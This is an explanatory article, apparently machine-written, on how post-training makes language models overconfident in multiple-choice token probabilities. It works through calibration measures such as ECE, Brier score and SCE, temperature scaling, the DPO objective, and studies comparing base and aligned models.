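# Why aligned language models have miscalibrated token probabilities, and what option order and output spread show about them

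## Token probabilities and how their calibration is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. People who work with these models often read a token's probability as the model's confidence. On this reading, a model that gives the letter B a probability of 0.95 on a multiple-choice question is 95 per cent sure that B is correct.

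Token probabilities are only as reliable as the model's calibration, which is how closely they match how often its answers are correct. Models trained only to predict text are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The assistants most people use have had further training and are usually overconfident on the same questions. Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong, partly because of how they measure calibration.

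Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report did show how training on human feedback affected calibration, but later releases did not follow its example. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose token probabilities anyone can read.

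### From logits to the probability of a letter

The last layer of the network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, and $T = 1$ gives the model's own token probabilities. Suppose the letters A to D have logits 4, 2, 1 and 1, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The probability of A falls to 0.55 at $T = 2$, where the distribution is flatter, and rises to 0.98 at $T = 0.5$.

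Changing the temperature doesn't change how the letters rank by probability, and a widely used fix for miscalibration relies on this. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the image and text classifiers of the time were overconfident. They removed most of the calibration error on most datasets by dividing all logits by one number fitted on held-out examples, a method they called temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this doesn't affect accuracy, because the top option stays the same.

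In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) measure a language model's confidence by giving it a question with lettered options. One of their two prompt formats ends with "Answer: (", so that a letter is the natural next token. They read off the probability of each letter at that position, then take the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence.

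The model has to see the lettered options before it answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model writing out its answer could put some of its probability on "Washington" and some on "George Washington, the first US president", and neither number would be its confidence that Washington is the answer. Answering with a letter avoids this because a letter is a single token with no paraphrases.

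The softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so some probability always goes to tokens other than the option letters, such as the first word of a sentence. The measured confidence in an option therefore depends on whether the probabilities of the four letters are first rescaled to sum to one. If a model puts 0.21 on B, 0.09 on the other three letters together and 0.70 on various ways of starting a sentence, its confidence in B is 0.21 without rescaling and 0.70 with it. The first figure is the probability that the reply begins with B, and the second is the probability of B given that the reply begins with one of the four letters. He and colleagues use the figure without rescaling. They call the model's uncertainty over how to begin its reply "format uncertainty" and its uncertainty over which option is right "answer uncertainty".

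### Base models and post-training

A base model is trained only to predict text. Any later training is called post-training, and a model that has been through it is called an aligned model. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair instructions with written responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those responses.

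Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people rank several responses from the fine-tuned model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model.

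The newest of these methods is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, and a response earns a fixed reward if the check finds its answer correct and nothing otherwise. This suits mathematics and instructions that a program can test.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the three post-training stages in the order SFT, DPO, RLVR. Comparing a base model with the final model shows only their combined effect, so model families with every intermediate stage released are valuable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses such a family, 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that all descend from one base model. Six of them were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

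Text prediction minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Guo and colleagues recall the standard result that this loss is lowest, in expectation, when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A reward for correct answers does not favour true probabilities in this way. If B is right in 75 per cent of cases like the one at hand, a model gets the most reward on average by answering B every time, which means giving B a probability of 1. A penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this to some degree, but the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no such penalty. Trained models may behave differently in practice, since training stops long before any objective reaches its optimum.

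### Calibrated to what?

The literature uses the word calibration in two senses. Calibration to correctness compares confidence with the share of answers that are right. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence gets 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

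$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

This is a property of a batch of answers. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether 0.8 was the right number.

Calibration to stated chances compares token probabilities with the odds implied by the prompt. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes a blind draw from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, with the text stopping just before the colour. Neither colour is the right answer, and a calibrated model would give red a probability of 0.502. GPT-4o gave it 0.997. A model could pass the exam test and fail this one, or the reverse, because the exam test measures probabilities against a record of right and wrong answers, while this one uses only the arithmetic in the prompt.

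For spread, the usual measure is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all probability lies on one outcome. The ideal distribution for the marble bag has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, while a split of 0.997 to 0.003 has about 0.03 bits. Lovering and colleagues subtract the ideal entropy from the model's, so a negative result means the model's distribution is too concentrated. Entropy does not depend on which outcome gets the most probability, so 0.997 on blue would give the same 0.03 bits.

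Discrimination is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level, and it is separate from calibration in either sense. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of calibration without discrimination. If every answer is assigned the model's overall accuracy as its confidence, the calibration error is zero, but right and wrong answers have the same confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 models and found the opposite, strong discrimination with high calibration error.

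Ranking answers by confidence is enough for deciding which to check first, but deciding whether to act on an answer at all requires the confidence level itself to be accurate. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only AUROC, which measures ranking, because the confidence percentages models write out are often on the wrong scale to begin with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is the less useful measure for deployment, since a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same score.

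Temperature can change AUROC when questions have four options, because it keeps the order of options within a question but not always the order of questions by top probability. Suppose a model splits its probability 0.50 to 0.50 between two options on one question, and on another puts 0.49 on one option and 0.17 on each of the other three. At $T = 0.5$ the top probability is still 0.50 on the first question but rises to about 0.73 on the second, so the second now ranks higher. *EpiCaR* (2026) makes the common statement that temperature does not affect AUROC, which is exactly true when questions have two options.

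### A worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

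$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 at 0.60 confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, so the gap is 0.20. Accuracy in the second group is 0.60, so there is no gap. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 0.95 contribute 0.0025 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.9025 each. The 24 right answers at 0.60 contribute 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 23.25, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.2325. AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.58, so this model's confidence is only slightly better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

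Replacing every confidence with 0.69, the model's overall accuracy, lowers ECE to zero. It also improves the Brier score, to 0.2139, although the confidences no longer help anyone decide which answers to doubt. This happens because the Brier score combines calibration, resolution and uncertainty, as *EpiCaR* notes. For the original answers, it is 0.024 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. The calibration term is the penalty for overconfidence. The resolution term reduces the score because the original confidences separate a group with 75 per cent accuracy from one with 60. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the model is right overall. A change in the Brier score from one model to another may come from any of the three, so a rise after post-training does not by itself show worse calibration.

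ECE uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy shows the direction, as does a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin.

### Why ECE values from different papers rarely compare

Kadavath and colleagues and He and colleagues count only the option with the highest probability. Others count every option, on the reasoning that a calibrated model which gives C a probability of 0.10 should find C right one time in ten. The difference is large. Let each of the 100 questions above have four options, with the leftover probability split evenly among the three that the model did not choose. The same answers then yield these scores:

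| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| ECE, chosen option only | 0.12 |
| ECE, all four options pooled | 0.06 |
| Brier score, chosen option only | 0.2325 |
| Brier score, averaged over all four options | 0.129 |
| Brier score, summed over the four options | 0.517 |

Careful papers state which version of the Brier score they use. For instance, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) uses a Brier score for the correctness of the prediction and states that this is not the full multiclass score.

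It can be unclear which options an ECE covers even when the paper states them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) write in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that they use the probabilities of all four options. Their highest ECE in that experiment is 0.4214, for an aligned Gemma 3 model with 58.14 per cent accuracy. A model with that accuracy that always put all its probability on one letter would have an ECE of about 0.42 on the chosen option, but only 0.21 over all four. The published figure therefore looks much more like a chosen-option ECE. The paper's comparison between base and aligned models may well stand, but its ECE values are not safe to compare with those pooled over all options in other papers.

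Static calibration error (SCE) is a measure built to count every option. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, compute a separate calibration error for each of the $K$ classes and take the plain average:

$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_1 + \mathrm{ECE}_2 + \dots + \mathrm{ECE}_K}{K}$$

In a test with lettered options, each letter is a class. To compute $\mathrm{ECE}_k$, one sorts the questions into bins by the probability the model gave letter $k$, then compares each bin's average probability with the share of its questions on which that letter was correct. Larger bins again count for more. If a model overrates A by 0.10 and underrates D by 0.10 at similar probabilities, pooling the letters lets the errors cancel, while SCE counts them separately.

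SCE is defined to treat each class separately, but a widely used implementation pools the classes, according to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022). The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) found that for some pairs of model and task, such as OLMo-7B on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, ECE fell after post-training while SCE rose or hardly moved. They give no formula for SCE, so it is unclear which version they computed.

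The choice of bins also affects the result. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each of 10 bins, and He and colleagues use "10 equal-sized bins", which could mean equal width or equal count. Nixon and colleagues observe that overconfident models' predictions cluster near 1, so one or two equal-width bins often determine the result. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If 50 answers at 0.82 are right 90 per cent of the time and 50 at 0.88 are right 80 per cent of the time, a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an ECE of 0, while two narrower bins that separate the groups give 0.08.

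The prompt also affects calibration, especially for base models. He et al. tested Llama models with no worked examples (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot). Without examples and with bare letters as the answer format, the base models put little probability on any letter and were underconfident, with a high ECE. Five examples showed them the format, and the ECE fell sharply. The aligned models changed much less. Post-training therefore appears to worsen calibration more when both models see examples. In a zero-shot study such as Oh and Hwang's, the base model's measured error may mostly reflect uncertainty about how to start a reply.

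### What the overconfidence could mean

In the earlier example, 45 of the 60 answers given a probability of 0.95 were right. ECE measures this gap of 0.20 but doesn't identify its cause. There are three competing explanations for gaps like this one, and they differ on what we can conclude about the model from an overconfident letter probability.

One view is that post-training only sharpens the probabilities. The model compares the options as it did before, but its logits are further apart, so an answer that should get 0.75 gets 0.95. If so, a suitable temperature should correct the probabilities, but a single temperature may not suit every answer. If the leftover probability is split evenly among the other three options, a temperature of about 1.84 lowers the 0.95 answers to 0.75, but it also lowers the 0.60 answers, which needed no correction, to 0.43.

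Another view is that post-training changes which options the model favours, in which case we would expect a misfit of that kind. On this view, the model now gives some options more probability for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct, perhaps because of their position in the list, and rescaling all the logits by the same factor cannot remove that bias.

The remaining view is that the letter's probability is the wrong measure of the model's confidence in its answer. It measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with that letter. If an aligned model has learned to open with a bare letter, or with a sentence, its uncertainty about the answer may show up elsewhere. The 0.95 would then describe the first token, and the model could still be well calibrated in the text that follows.

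## The view that post-training only sharpens the probabilities

Much of the case for the sharpening view rests on a short experiment from 2022, in which researchers at Anthropic largely corrected an RLHF model's overconfidence by changing one number. If that result generalizes, an aligned model still has its base model's confidence information but exaggerates it.

### One temperature for three tests

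Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models. They tested four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The questions came from BIG-bench (a large mixed collection of tasks), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), the logic test LogiQA, the reading test QuALITY, and TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular misconceptions.

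The largest models were well calibrated on all of these, including LogiQA, which was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and worked examples in the prompt improved it further. Across the BIG-bench tasks, calibration was not visibly related to accuracy. Size may matter less than these results suggest, since *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration even in base models of a billion parameters or fewer, although it used free-text answers grouped by meaning instead of option letters.

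Base models were not calibrated on everything. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration on MMLU both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. If post-training only sharpens the probabilities, it would also exaggerate mistakes like this one.

The researchers then ran what they call a quick experiment on a helpful and harmless model trained from the same base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, which did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. But setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

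The strongest part of the evidence is that Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature for all three tests. If RLHF had changed the options' probabilities in a different way on each question, a single temperature would be unlikely to work on all three. They also cite earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

Still, this was one training recipe from 2022, and the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. Results on newer models are mixed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that a temperature fitted on labelled answers cut ECE on MMLU from 23.68 to 9.75 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, an aligned model from Google, which still leaves considerable error.

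### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known picture of the problem, a pair of reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU questions. The ECE is 0.007 for GPT-4 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

The post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 suggests that it was close to the most overconfident that a model of its accuracy can be. The diagrams plot the probabilities of all four letters, and the ECE probably covers all four as well, which would limit how high it can go for an accurate model. A model with GPT-4's published MMLU accuracy of 86.4 per cent that always put all its probability on one letter would have an ECE of only 0.068. This comparison is rough because accuracy on the subset may have been different.

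The figure's two diagrams don't show whether this was sharpening, or whether a single temperature would have corrected it. OpenAI states that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but gives no further detail about the training method, the data or the size of the model, so outsiders can't tell which training step worsened the calibration.

The same report also has indirect evidence. Sharpening does not change which option is most probable, so it cannot change accuracy. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to both versions, and the average score was 73.7 per cent for the base model and 74.0 after RLHF. Scores on individual exams changed more. Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7 per cent, and a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7 to 63.3. Some of these differences are chance, because the exams are short and the model wrote out a randomly sampled explanation before each answer.

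The TruthfulQA results are harder to reconcile with pure sharpening. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved its score substantially, so post-training almost certainly changed which option had the highest probability on these questions.

It is also uncertain how far the MMLU result extends to other questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam and found it only mildly overconfident. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cite OpenAI's report in 2026 for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

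Open models allow a cleaner comparison. He et al. tested the 33-billion-parameter Llama 1 and its aligned descendant Vicuna on MMLU with five worked examples. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 57.76 per cent for Llama and 58.63 per cent for Vicuna, but average confidence rose from 58.04 to 76.30 per cent. This is consistent with sharpening but doesn't prove it, because two models can have the same accuracy while answering different questions correctly.

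There is also some evidence that confidence remains informative through further reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, this training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy and left its AUROC about the same, at 0.809. However, the model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not compare an aligned model with its base.

### What a temperature does to the numbers

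With two options, temperature has a simple effect on the log odds, which is the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. It divides them by $T$:

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, or log odds of 2.94. Dividing the log odds by 2.5 gives 1.18, which is odds of about 3.2 to 1 and a probability of 0.76. Positive log odds stay positive after the division, so the same option is still favoured.

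With more options, the result also depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. This table shows what happens to the top option at a temperature of 2.5:

| Probability at $T = 1$ | Two options | Four options, remainder split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

This is why a temperature can change the ranking of questions by confidence when there are more than two options. If post-training sharpened the probabilities for every question by the same factor, it disturbed the base model's ranking, and the right temperature restores it.

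The figures in the table assume that the temperature applies to the option letters alone, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Applying it to the whole vocabulary gives a very different result. Suppose a model gives A 0.95 and B 0.049, and spreads the last 0.001 evenly over 100,000 other tokens. At a temperature of 2.5, each of those tokens gains a little, but together they end up with nearly all the probability, and A drops to about 0.015.

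### When reward training amounts to sharpening

Whether one temperature can undo preference training depends on what the training rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model, seen as a way of choosing responses $y$) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

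Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference and is zero only when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

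$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it costs nothing exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the ideal policy is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

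Reward training adds the reward gap between two answers, divided by $\beta$, to their reference log odds, whereas sharpening multiplies those log odds by a constant. The two give the same result only if the reward gap is proportional to the reference log odds. For example, a temperature of 2.5 undoes the training exactly only if the gap divided by $\beta$ is 1.5 times the reference log odds for every pair of answers on every question.

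The proportion would be exact if human raters preferred $a$ to $b$ as often as the reference model would choose $a$ over $b$. RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the log odds that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ equal the reward gap. The reward gap would then equal the reference log odds, and the ideal policy would multiply those log odds by $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of 11, enough to raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.99.

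Rewarding correct answers gives something close to sharpening under weaker assumptions. Suppose the reference model is calibrated, each question has two options, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. An answer with probability $p$ is right in a share $p$ of such cases. If the model can't tell those cases apart, what counts is the average reward gap, $2p - 1$. This is not proportional to the log odds, but it comes close when $p$ is moderate. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the results are:

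| Reference model | After ideal reward training | Then at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.941 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

A single temperature brings every value back to within about 0.03 of its original value. This may be the best theoretical reason to expect a repair like that of Kadavath and colleagues to work reasonably well but not perfectly.

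The argument fails when the reward depends on something other than the reference model's own confidence. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40, and the reward gap divided by $\beta$ is 2. If the first answer has the higher reward, the probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.08. If the second does, they become about 0.17 and 0.83. No temperature can undo that second result, because raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards 0.50 but leaves the second answer ahead.

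A single temperature can fail to restore the reference model's probabilities even when the reward always favours the answer that was already more likely. If training raises that answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92, restoring it takes a temperature of 5.9. If the probability starts at 0.90 and the reward gap is the same, training raises it to 0.985, and restoring it takes a temperature of only 1.9.

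Developers often want the reward to overturn the reference model's choice. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of human text should reflect it, but nobody wants an assistant to assert it in half of its replies on the subject. GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA looks like this kind of change. The reward may also depend on traits unrelated to correctness, for instance if a reward model favours confident answers. Raising the temperature does little to remove a preference for confident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models still preferred confident phrases to hedged ones at the highest temperature available.

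The derivation leaves out several features of real training. The reference model is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the formula does not cover SFT's effects on the base model. Vicuna, for example, became more confident after training on shared chat conversations without any reward. The formula also applies to whole responses, so if a model keeps writing after the answer letter, the letter's probability depends on the rewards of everything that might follow. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as with Olmo 3, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, and no finite temperature could recover the original odds.

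### What the view predicts

The strict version of the sharpening view predicts that the aligned model will choose the same option as the base model on every question. If one plots the aligned model's log odds against the base model's for each pair of options, the points should fall on a straight line through zero with a slope above 1. GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA are evidence against this version. A weaker version, in which the points cluster around such a line, could still be true.

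If post-training only sharpens the probabilities, a temperature fitted on one test should also work on others, including tests on different subjects. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They predict a separate temperature for each token because the shift in calibration after RLHF varies.

Shuffling the answer options also tests this view. If a base model slightly favours A, sharpening will make it favour A more strongly, but cannot make it favour a different position. The aligned model should therefore change its answer under a new order exactly when the base model does. If it changes its answer more often, or favours a different letter, post-training has done more than sharpen the probabilities.

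Sharpening should also be reversible in open-ended writing. Sampling each token at a higher temperature should restore the base model's range of continuations, because sharpening makes the less likely ones rarer without changing their ranking.

When the prompt states nearly even chances and the base model gets them right, the view predicts that post-training will distort them little. In the draw from 98 blue and 99 red marbles, multiplying the log odds by 2.5 moves the probability of red only from 0.5025 to 0.5063. Sharpening of that strength could produce GPT-4o's probability of 0.997 for red only if the base model already gave red about 0.91.

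## The view that post-training changes what the model favours

On this view, post-training sharpens a model's probabilities and also changes which options it favours, whereas sharpening alone would preserve the base model's ranking. In 2023, He and colleagues made the main experimental case that preferences change, and later work describes how each kind of training could cause this.

Much of the evidence shows only that the probabilities of the answers have changed, which sharpening also does. To tell the two views apart, we need signs that the ranking has changed, such as different accuracy, different choices, or confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

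### Separating the answer from the format

He and colleagues split the probability of a reply into two factors. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the reply and $F$ the reply's format, for instance opening with an option letter. If every reply belongs to exactly one format, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The factor $p(y \mid x, F)$ represents answer uncertainty, and $p(F \mid x)$ represents format uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model puts 0.30 on the four letters together and 0.21 on B, so its format factor is 0.30 and its answer factor for B is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Training that only teaches the model to open with a letter could raise the format factor to 1, which would give B a probability of 0.70. If B gets 0.95 after training, the answer factor must have changed.

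He and colleagues write the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on, so that they can observe the factors separately. They estimate the format factor as the probability of the opening bracket, and the answer factor as the probability of a letter after the bracket.

They assume that a base model's answer factor is already well calibrated, and that the format makes the model underconfident without worked examples. As this predicts, supplying the bracket in the prompt removes much of the difference between zero-shot and five-shot calibration. The assumption fitted the largest base model, Llama 2 70B, best. Smaller base models may have had miscalibrated answer factors before any post-training.

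### Base and aligned models on seven tasks

He and colleagues compared Llama 1 with Vicuna and Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, LogiQA, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA (everyday knowledge), CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic) and IMDB (whether a film review is positive). Averaged over tasks and prompt formats, every aligned model had a higher ECE than its base model. The accuracy gap between aligned and base models shrank or reversed as the models grew, but the calibration gap remained.

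Some individual tasks were exceptions. Without worked examples, some base models were so underconfident that the aligned model had the lower ECE. With five examples, the aligned model could lose that advantage, as it did on HellaSwag.

The worked examples are also the best evidence that format alone does not explain the miscalibration. They changed how the aligned models began their replies but hardly changed the calibration. Calibration changed more when the researchers presented the questions as a conversation, which is how people normally use these models. Even then, it only reached the level that the plain prompt had already given, and the models were still overconfident.

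He et al. conclude that post-training alters the answer factor. Pure sharpening would alter it too, so their comparison fits both views. A better argument against pure sharpening is that the temperature that best brings Llama-2-Chat back towards Llama 2 varies widely from task to task. If post-training sharpened all tasks by the same factor, the best temperature would be the same for each.

### Two training pipelines, stage by stage

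To see when the change happens, He and colleagues use two families of open models. AlpacaFarm starts from Llama 1 7B and applies SFT, then RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and applies SFT, then DPO. The post-training data for both families consists of free-form questions and answers, with little of the subject knowledge that MMLU tests.

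Llama's confidence on MMLU rose after both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. Mistral's stayed the same after SFT and rose sharply after DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only aligned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration, so SFT does not always harm calibration. The format factor changed at every stage in both families, by varying amounts.

Confidence on MMLU therefore rose even though the training taught the models little about its subjects. He and colleagues suggest that the training data conflate correctness with presentation, because preferred responses are usually better in both. Training then changes the answer factor even where a change of format would have been enough.

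### Six ways of training on a toy task

To test this explanation, He and colleagues trained Llama 1 7B on a simple multiple-choice task, picking the option that matches a given English word. The base model got 70.3 per cent right without examples. They then varied which part of the reply they trained the model on.

In the three SFT versions, the loss covered only the opening bracket, only the letter, or both. In the three DPO versions, each pair of responses differed in format, in choice, or in both. The preferred format was a direct answer such as "(A)", and the other was "It's (A)". After 500 training steps, accuracy was measured on the toy task and calibration on MMLU, which the training had not covered.

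| Scheme | What the training acts on | Toy accuracy | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Format | The bracket only | 63.5% | Close to the base model |
| DPO-Format | Two formats, same letter | 95.8% | Close to the base model |
| SFT-Choice | The letter only | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO-Choice | Two letters, same format | 100% | Most overconfident |
| SFT-Mixed | Bracket and letter | 100% | Overconfident |
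| DPO-Mixed | Two letters, two formats | 99.95% | Overconfident |

The last column uses the base model given five worked examples as the baseline. Both format schemes made the model more likely to open with a bracket but left its accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU roughly unchanged. All four schemes that trained the model's choice of answer made it overconfident on MMLU, even though the training task, picking out a matching word, is unrelated to MMLU subjects such as law and chemistry.

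Toy accuracy is high under DPO-Format even though both responses in a pair contain the same letter. DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, so raising the probability of "(A)" relative to "It's (A)" raises both the probability of the bracket and the probability of A after a bare bracket. If the shared letter was the correct one, the scheme also trained the model to answer correctly. DPO-Format therefore separates format from choice less cleanly than SFT-Format does. The result also shows that a model's answers on one task can improve a great deal without worsening its calibration on another.

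One objection is that the experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model and a toy task. He et al. partly accept this, calling the schemes a proof of concept and saying it is unclear how to control the two uncertainties separately when training on open-ended questions.

One advantage of the toy task is that it teaches nothing about MMLU's subjects, so new knowledge can't explain the rise in confidence. The small scale matters less for the direction of the effect, since the same study found overconfidence in aligned models up to 70 billion parameters. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. The choice schemes train directly on option letters, which ordinary chat data rarely contain, so AlpacaFarm and Zephyr may have become overconfident in another way.

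The schemes are also compatible with sharpening, because a model could become overconfident on MMLU while ranking every option as before. He and colleagues observe that training on choices can raise accuracy on MMLU, which sharpening cannot do. They add that the gain is marginal for strong base models such as Mistral and Llama 2 70B, so most of the change in those models could still be sharpening.

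### Fine-tuning on one correct response

The loss used in SFT gives a simple reason for rising confidence. For a target token $y$ the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Each training step raises the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. The derivatives are zero only at $p_y = 1$, which no finite logits can produce, so the updates shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1 but never stop. With two options, the loss is 0.127 when the target's logit is 2 above the other, 0.018 when it is 4 above, and 0.0003 when it is 8 above.

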